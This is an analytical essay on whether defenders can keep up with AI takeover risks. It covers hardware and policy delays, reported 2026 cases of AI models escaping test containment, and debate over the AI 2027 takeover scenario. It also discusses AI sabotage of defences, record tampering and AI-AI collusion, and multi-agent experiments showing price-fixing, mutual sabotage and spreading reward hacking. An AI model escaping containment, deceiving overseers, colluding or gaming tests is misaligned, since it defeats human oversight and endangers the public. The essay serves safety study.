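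Power grids depend on heavy machinery that can take years to replace. The US government's National Infrastructure Advisory Council reported in 2024 that large transformers took 80 to 210 weeks to arrive. AI can find the weakest point in a grid in an afternoon, but a spare transformer for that point could take four years. Laws can take even longer. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models began only in August 2026, more than five years later.

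Encryption shows how much the speed of putting a defence in place depends on who has to agree to it. Large quantum computers would break much of today's encryption, so America's standards agency asked for replacements in 2016 and published the first standards in 2024. In 2022 the American government set 2035 as its target for moving its own systems. Anthropic's *Security* lists a joint statement from December 2026 on the same transition. Signal, which controls the app at both ends of a conversation, started using quantum-resistant encryption in 2023.

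| Defence | Time on record | What AI can speed up | What it may not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch for an exploited flaw | 87 days to install (median) | Finding, writing and testing the fix | Scheduled shutdowns, old equipment |
| Covid-19 vaccine | 11 months to authorisation, another year to reach half the world | Design, analysis of results | Waiting for trial outcomes, production, delivery |
| Cleaner indoor air | Over 3 years to a voluntary standard | Sensors, building plans | Purchase, installation, owners' consent |
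| Large transformers | 80 to 210 weeks to arrive | Finding weak points, design | Manufacture, transport |
| EU rules for general-purpose AI | Over 5 years from proposal to enforcement | Drafting, analysis | Negotiation, votes |

These times can be shortened. Before Covid-19, the fastest new vaccine had taken about four years. Governments cut that to under a year by paying for factories before the trials had finished and letting the stages overlap. Fear can make people agree much faster, but it speeds up construction less.

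An attacker may face the same delays. In the discussion under *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025), Davidson argued that if both a takeover and the defences against it need years of physical construction, defenders whose AI is six months behind should be fine. Kokotajlo feared that six months was too far behind, because the stronger AI might think of a strategy the defenders had missed or sabotage their preparations. Davidson's argument is strongest for takeovers that rely on robot armies and new factories. It is weaker for cyberattacks, which need no construction, and for engineered diseases, which may need only a laboratory to make but require changes to millions of buildings to defend against.

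### The missing defence against AI-induced psychosis

In the same discussion, Yudkowsky challenged people who expect continuous progress to keep defensive AI ahead of destructive AI. By July 2025, journalists had reported that some chatbot users developed or deepened delusions during long conversations, a phenomenon often called *AI-induced psychosis*. Yudkowsky asked where the AI was that could talk people out of these delusions, and why nobody had built it beforehand. He added that even after Covid-19, governments had not shut down *gain-of-function* research, which can make viruses more dangerous, or invested heavily in fast defences.

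Lack of ability probably wasn't the main reason nobody built one. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had already found that a short conversation with GPT-4 Turbo lowered people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, and that the effect lasted at least two months. Psychotic delusions are much harder to shift, but this was a promising start. No company turned it into a protection against chatbots' own effects. People with delusions rarely look for a product that will argue with them, and chatbot companies had little reason to advertise the problem. This supports Yudkowsky's objection, because nobody built the defence even though the AI existed.

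One reply is that harm brings a response after a delay. *Rolling Stone* described several cases in May 2025. In October, OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that it had changed its model with the help of more than 170 mental-health clinicians. It estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that the change had cut unwanted responses by 65% to 80%, depending on the type of conversation. This evidence comes from OpenAI's tests of its own product, but it shows a response within about five months. Yudkowsky's other example also partly fits this reply. In May 2025, five years after the pandemic began, an American executive order paused federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

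This case shows that continuity doesn't produce defences automatically. It is consistent with the weaker claim that people respond once they see harm, but such responses protect the world from a takeover only if smaller, visible harms of the same kind come first, and a misaligned AI may hold back until it expects to succeed. Computer security has one advantage over mental health here, because banks, governments and software companies already pay people to look for attacks that haven't happened yet.

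### What changed after AI models escaped their test environments

Several early failures came to light in 2026. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet from a test environment and accessed real systems. OpenAI had a similar incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cited that incident and early signs that the company's next model, Astra, might have reached its "critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). Its plan included making its research environments more secure.

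A month later, on 20 September, another model escaped containment. The internal research model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and the mechanism for stopping the model failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October. During the pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning before they continue it. A *safety case* is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough. Aviation and nuclear power already use them.

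OpenAI published the fuller rules on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Training now runs without an internet connection and stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet anyway. A central system can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reported. OpenAI also continually tests the containment with its strongest models.

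The first fix wasn't enough. The second goes further because it removes the connection instead of closing one gap in a filter, and it directly addresses the failed stop mechanism. OpenAI published the rules about two months after the second escape, a much shorter delay than most of those outside software. As with Anthropic's internal repairs, no outsider had to agree, so OpenAI can also relax the rules on its own if a competitor pulls ahead. The rules were less than three weeks old in early December, so it is too soon to say whether they will last. They also protect only against OpenAI's models, and do nothing to prepare hospitals or power companies for other developers' models.

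### Proposals to buy time

If defenders can't move faster, they could still gain time if stronger AI arrived later or reached them first. An American executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). A month is long enough to search some vital programs and begin writing fixes, but the typical organisation needs almost three times as long just to install one. Government agencies would also have to tell the software's maintainers what they found. The Information reported that in early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell how much of the early-access period goes into defence.

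Other proposals would slow frontier AI development itself. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival companies. On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which the companies would agree on and revise over time (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, November 2026). To pass each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate.

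Such a scheme needs a measure of ability, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, suggested *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Perplexity has the advantage of being a single number that changes smoothly, whereas scores on most tests eventually reach their maximum.

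Kaplan published Anthropic's own perplexity figures four days later and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea, but raised three objections. Perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, developers can easily game it, and a limit on it would push them towards reinforcement learning, which can improve a model's skills without improving its prediction of text. If Ivanov's estimate for open-weight models also holds for the leading ones, a freeze on perplexity would only halve the pace of progress, and companies would have a strong incentive to get around it.

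The proposal also ties each step to the safeguards of the company taking it. A company's safeguards can be ready long before everyone else's defences, because a laboratory can disconnect its training systems in days while a power company waits years for a transformer. A limit would do more to help those other defences keep up if companies also had to show that most users had received fixes for the flaws their last model found.

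The effect of a slowdown also depends on who takes part. If only the leading American companies slow down, their time lead over rivals shrinks, while defenders gain time to install the defences they already have. Both effects help until a rival passes the limit without adequate safeguards. The leaders would then have to break their promise or fall behind.

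## Written scenarios of an AI takeover attempt and the replies to them

In a takeover attempt, how long a leader's advantage lasts, which defences are ready and who agrees to slow down all affect one another. One way to study them together is to write a dated story of an attempt. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025.

Writing a scenario can show whether a set of beliefs about the future is consistent. Anyone who expects good AI to protect the world, for example, has to decide who builds it and when, and may find that no date works. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that many ambitious plans prove unworkable when people work through them this way. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* uses the example of a law that makes AI companies pay for the harm they cause. The law does little in a scenario where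 AI kills everyone, because nobody is left to sue. Its supporters can reply that misuse by people is the more likely danger, and the two sides can then argue about which future is more plausible. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, also uses scenarios to show how different assumptions about progress and concentration of power lead to different problems.

A story can't show how likely its ending is. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote what they thought was the most likely next development at each point. If a story has ten steps and each is 80% likely given the ones before, it has an 11% chance of coming true. A takeover could still be likely, because other paths could lead to one. The same arithmetic applies to stories in which people keep control.

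### The race ending

*AI 2027* has two endings, and in the one called "race", almost everyone dies. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own AI research in 2027 and is soon making a year of algorithmic progress every week. The Chinese company DeepCent is about two months behind. OpenBrain's safety researchers find evidence, but not proof, that its best model is working against them. A committee of company and government representatives votes to keep using the model because a pause might give China the lead. The model then designs its successor to be loyal to it.

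The successor doesn't attack anyone at first. It gives excellent advice, the economy booms, and officials let it run more and more of industry and the armed forces. China's best AI is also misaligned, and in 2029 the two systems negotiate what looks like a peace treaty. Under the treaty, a jointly designed AI called Consensus-1 replaces them both. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 releases a dozen engineered diseases in major cities and sends drones to kill the survivors.

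Unlike the story of Sable, this scenario does not require an overnight leap in ability, so it is compatible with a continuous takeoff. The takeover succeeds because the second and fifth premises of the crowded-world argument fail. By 2030 no independent AI is close to the most capable systems, and the last one that was close has joined the attacker.

### Buterin's three defences

In *My response to AI 2027* (July 2025), Buterin objected to the scenario's last step, in which the leading AI easily kills everyone. He set aside how soon superhuman AI will arrive and whether it will be dangerous by default. In his reading, the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's economic and defensive abilities stay roughly where they were. But the same scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. Buterin argued that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories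 by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to fit filters, lamps and sensors in people's buildings.

He combines three measures against disease. Filters, ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light might cut transmission through the air fourfold. Tests that detect infection within hours, so that people can isolate, might cut it threefold. Even a crude boost to the immune defences of the airways might cut it by a factor of 1.5. If the effects multiply, the total reduction is 18-fold (4 × 3 × 1.5).

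Measles is among the most infectious diseases known. In a population without immunity, each case leads to about 15 more. Dividing 15 by 18 gives 0.83, so 100 cases would lead to 83, then 69, and the outbreak would die out after about 600 cases in all.

Buterin's estimate of the combined reduction, perhaps 10- to 20-fold, leaves little margin. At tenfold, each measles case would still lead to 1.5 more. The result depends as much on how many places have cleaner air. If only half of the places where people infect one another had it, cleaner air would cut transmission by a factor of 1.6 instead of four. The total reduction would then be 7.2-fold, and each case would lead to about two more. Cleaner air has spread slowly so far, so this is a serious weakness.

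A new disease is also harder to test for. The usual PCR tests detect only genetic sequences their designers already know, so Buterin relies on monitoring that can pick up unfamiliar ones. Without the threefold reduction from testing, each case would lead to 2.5 more. None of the measures that slow transmission would save the people the attacker infects directly.

Buterin accepts that a biological war with AI would be extremely dangerous, and that these measures wouldn't stop mosquito-sized killer drones. But he thinks a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already holds a powerful position. This fits Yudkowsky's point that a misaligned AI will wait until it is almost sure of success. Because such an AI can keep waiting, the defences have to keep improving.

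Buterin expects defence to win in software in the long run. An attacker with the only superhuman bug-finding AI would find many flaws at first, but once such AI is widely available, developers can use it to remove flaws before they release their code. He expects some flaws to remain where programmers struggle to specify what they want or companies prefer new features to security. He thinks neither exception applies to the systems that keep people alive. He would also have hardware factories designed so that outsiders can verify what they make.

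His evidence is weaker than his reasoning. He relies partly on a chart of falling bug rates that he made with an AI research tool, and he assumes the best security practice throughout. The machine-checked proofs of 2026 support his view of what is possible, but patches are installed slowly, which counts against his timing. He also argues that if 100 million superintelligent copies can't write secure code, superintelligence must be weaker than the scenario implies, but this follows only if the copies are trying to help.

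Buterin wants people to defend themselves against persuasion by getting information from many sources and having their own AI, which runs on their device and is loyal to them. An early example is a Taiwanese app that checks messages for rumours and suspicious links. A person facing a superhuman persuader would then have the help of an analyst that was only slightly less capable. Buterin accepts that universal use is unlikely in the time available, but thinks protecting politicians, civil servants and key programmers could be enough. This defence might not help much in the race ending, where the AI gains influence mainly through good advice and ordinary lobbying, because an analyst that checked each piece of advice might find nothing wrong with it.

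All three defences are useful only under certain conditions, which Buterin sets out himself:

1. Local authorities, not all of them puppets of the leading AI, control physical security, including protection against diseases and drones.
2. The leading AI can't hack everyone else's defences and disable them at once.
3. The leading AI doesn't control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

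On the first, he thinks governments might all buy their security systems from one supplier, or they might combine locally developed technology with open-source software.

### Whether any rival would be left

Kokotajlo reposted the essay with his own comments and agreed with some of its points. He thought real events would be messier than the scenario, perhaps more like a war than a single clean strike. He also accepted that it is dangerous to assume the only way forward is to build one dominant AI and make sure it is aligned.

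Kokotajlo's main reply was that by 2030 nobody independent would have an AI good enough to build the defences. He saw no contradiction in the cures for ageing, because he imagined OpenBrain's and DeepCent's systems developing them. He also imagined the leading companies buying their competitors, joining forces with them or driving them out of business during 2028, though he acknowledged that, as far as he remembered, the scenario doesn't say this explicitly. Buterin had therefore found a real gap in the story, which Kokotajlo filled with an assumption about how companies and governments behave. The takeover depends more on that assumption than on the engineered diseases.

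Kokotajlo also thought defenders probably could not overcome a six-month lead. He said he would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the front even during an intelligence explosion. Judging by their public models, the three leading companies were that close in late 2026, but no intelligence explosion was under way.

He gave no calculation for either figure, and their meaning depends on the pace of progress. A rival three months behind could be close enough in a slow takeoff but hopelessly behind in a fast one. If ability grows sixfold a year, a three-month lead makes the leader only 1.6 times as capable, but at ten times that pace it makes the leader 88 times as capable. At OpenBrain's speed in September 2027, a rival three months behind would be missing about 13 years of algorithmic progress.

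Kokotajlo added that at least one of the close rivals must have a trustworthy AI, and he expected the extra work of making one trustworthy to delay a company by more than three months. In that case, the companies with the safest AI would tend to be too far behind to help.

Davidson replied that six months matters little if a takeover and the defences against it both take years to build. For example, if both sides need three years, work equally fast, and the defenders start six months late, the defenders will have finished five-sixths of their work when the attacker is ready. Davidson concluded that the world would be much safer even if only one company had solved alignment, and that this was a reason not to merge all AI development into a single project.

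Equal speed is a generous assumption. Kokotajlo pointed out that France could make its power grid and networks immune to hacking and still lose the war, because it would have to beat an army of robots from factories in both America and China, the two largest economies. Buterin's defences might prevent a sudden massacre but still leave the attacker able to win by force.

Lukas Finnveden, another researcher in the discussion, suggested that governments could keep military power divided by buying AI for different units from different companies. Kokotajlo agreed that America could do this but didn't expect it to in the scenario, because it would slow the race with China and officials would already have decided that OpenBrain's AI was safe.

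### Defences built by the AI under suspicion

The researcher Abram Demski argued that even if the defences would work, AI would develop all of them in the scenario, and the best AIs are on the attacker's side. Those AIs could fail to produce the one defence that mattered, or produce a poor version. Another commenter imagined an AI that designs a deadly virus together with a filter that stops every virus except that one.

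Davidson thought this kind of sabotage might give the AI away. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts to make their own list separately. If the experts had an excellent idea the AI had left out, the company would have some evidence of sabotage and could train the AI against it. Davidson doubted that a real company would put in so much effort.

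Kokotajlo expected the misaligned AI to get away with spending heavily on every defensive project except the ones that would stop it. He compared it to OpenAI. If OpenAI's leaders cared a great deal about preventing a concentration of power, he argued, they would be developing better corporate governance and lobbying to make it compulsory. In his view they aren't, but few people treat this as proof of bad intentions because experts disagree about what a company in that position should do.

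Finnveden replied that OpenAI would change its behaviour if the government and most of civil society pushed it to, and that a company has at least that much influence over its own AI. Kokotajlo accepted that the situation would be different if the whole company distrusted the AI, but he had been imagining that its leaders trusted the AI and a few employees were worried. They therefore disagreed mostly about whether the people in charge would become suspicious in time.

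Davidson's test is also limited because human experts can only notice that an idea was left out if people can think of it. A rival company's AI could draw up a better list for comparison, just as it could recheck a search for software flaws, but only if it isn't helping the first AI.

### Bargains between AIs and people

Finnveden expected that if there were several misaligned superintelligences and no aligned one, they would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Davidson asked why they wouldn't make a deal with people instead, since a single one could expose all the others and people could openly offer a reward for doing so.

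Finnveden doubted that people would credibly promise AIs a large share of all future resources. He also thought that once AIs became capable enough, people could no longer judge which AIs were misaligned or which safety proposals would keep humans in charge.

Davidson answered that people have an advantage in making promises because they intend to keep using their laws and courts. An AI plotting to lie and seize power gives its partners little reason to trust it, much as revolutionaries often turn on one another after they win. The reward might not need to be large either, if each additional resource is worth less to the AI than the last.

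This last point can change an AI's decision. Suppose three AIs think a joint takeover has a 30% chance of success. They plan to split the world's resources equally if they succeed, and would get nothing if they failed. Each therefore expects to get 10% of the world's resources on average. An AI that values every unit of resources equally would turn down a guaranteed 5% from people. But if the value it gets grows only with the square root of its resources, the guaranteed 5% is worth 0.22 and the gamble 0.17, so it would accept the offer.

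Finnveden wasn't persuaded. He put the chance that people would make a generous offer below 50%, even if one would prevent a takeover. He also argued that people make mistakes, whereas developers would keep making the AIs smarter until the AIs stopped making mistakes. He expected the AIs to arrange for each of them to keep some bargaining power after the takeover, so that none had to rely on the others' promises. Davidson conceded that superintelligent AIs would eventually be competent enough to pursue useful deals and that people might not be. He still thought fear of exposure would limit the AIs to plots too complicated for a defector to explain.

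Thane Ruthenis thought that people couldn't make a real deal with a superintelligence because they couldn't enforce it. This objection is weaker in a crowded world, where people might rely on other AIs to enforce the deal. But those AIs would have to be strong and trustworthy, so the argument still depends on whether at least one such AI exists.

### The story retold with closer rivals

Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version of the scenario that runs to 2035 and shows how the misaligned AIs fail. He predicted that Buterin would struggle to say who builds the tools that resist persuasion, because nobody could build them until 2028, and by then OpenBrain's AI might be undermining anyone who tried.

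Kokotajlo's own group, the AI Futures Project, later tested part of this in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a story where OpenBrain has two American rivals only one month behind. One of them, Elaris Labs, has an AI that turns out to be aligned. OpenBrain's misaligned AI expects to be shut down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself and allies with China's AI, which is also misaligned.

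The American government has OpenBrain's and Elaris's systems test each other for misalignment. The results are ambiguous because OpenBrain's AI has tampered with its own records and cast suspicion on Elaris's. The president shuts down OpenBrain's AI anyway, but copies escape. They offer to help dozens of governments stand up to the United States, and more than a dozen begin to use them. This strategy resembles Cortés's alliances with the Aztecs' enemies.

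The two misaligned AIs put their chance of a successful takeover at only 10%, so they negotiate with Elaris's aligned AI. The Chinese AI gets half of space beyond Earth, OpenBrain's AI gets a quarter, and the last quarter goes to Elaris's AI and the United States with its allies. To enforce the deal, they have to shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power for months while factories make new chips.

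People survive in this version, although they permanently lose three-quarters of space. Closer competition isn't the only reason for the change, because the author also made alignment slightly easier and the government somewhat more competent. He says he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the group. Kokotajlo found the events a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic. Even with rivals one month apart, the American companies merge within the year, which matches Kokotajlo's earlier prediction. But he helped choose the events, so the second story isn't independent support for the first.

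The AI Futures Project's commentary also lists the advantages of aligned and misaligned AIs. An aligned AI can tell the truth about itself and count on human support, which in the story brings it far more computing power. A misaligned AI can break laws, act without permission and exploit any field in which attack is easier than defence. AIs with equal test scores may therefore not be evenly matched.

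### How AI agents behave in groups

Experiments with current models give some evidence on whether AIs tend to cooperate with one another. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a market game in which three to eight agents sold the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

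Anthropic gave three copies of the same model incompatible orders to rewrite one program, each in a different language, without telling them about each other. The copies soon began to sabotage each other by locking accounts and spreading malicious code. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. This fits Finnveden's expectation that more capable AIs will be better at reaching agreements. But in many of the truces, the agents apologised and asked a person to step in instead of conspiring.

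Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes several real cases in which agents worked together on things they shouldn't have done, including one in which a group of OpenAI agents secretly coordinated to hack another company.

The largest set of experiments tests whether bad behaviour spreads by example. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so that every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents to write code aimed at particular tests. An agent could honestly submit a correct program and fail, or stop and report the problem, or it could cheat by writing code that gave the answer the faulty test expected. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each round, and fixed the plan for each experiment beforehand.

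| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but a third of the agents who then saw a cheat still cheated, perhaps because it showed them a method that worked. Approval also made a large difference. In one experiment, being told in a single sentence that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests led 30 of 68 agents to cheat on their own.

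Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Every agent saw the latest work of six neighbours, but not whether it had been accepted or rejected. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds.

These results count against the fifth premise, that enough AIs will resist, but what the agents did fell far short of a takeover. They copied a shortcut in a task they already had, without making a plan, hiding it from people or giving anything up for one another. The habit was also mostly short-lived. After seeing a cheat accepted, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those who hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes,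 the figures were 39% and 32%. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

Most of the evidence also comes from one OpenAI model, which Vaid used in the first 14 experiments, including all the network experiments. Other OpenAI models copied accepted cheats too, some less often. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied them, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A group of different models might therefore resist cheating better than 256 copies of one model, though Vaid's networks didn't test this. The advantage would shrink if, as Demski fears, companies train their models with similar methods and data.

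Honest agents could do a lot to stop the spread of cheating if they spoke up early. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning in the team's chat reduced that to 12, and two warnings reduced it to two. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes rewarding some agents for detecting and reporting collusion, so that such reports become more common. These agents wouldn't have to be right every time, because a fair chance of exposure might deter the others.

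Warnings were much less effective once the system had approved the cheat. Vaid found that 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when the same cheat carried no label. People may not respond to approval as these agents did, but the race ending also depends on a warning that comes after approval. OpenBrain's researchers circulate theirs only after the company has put the suspect AI in charge of its computer security.
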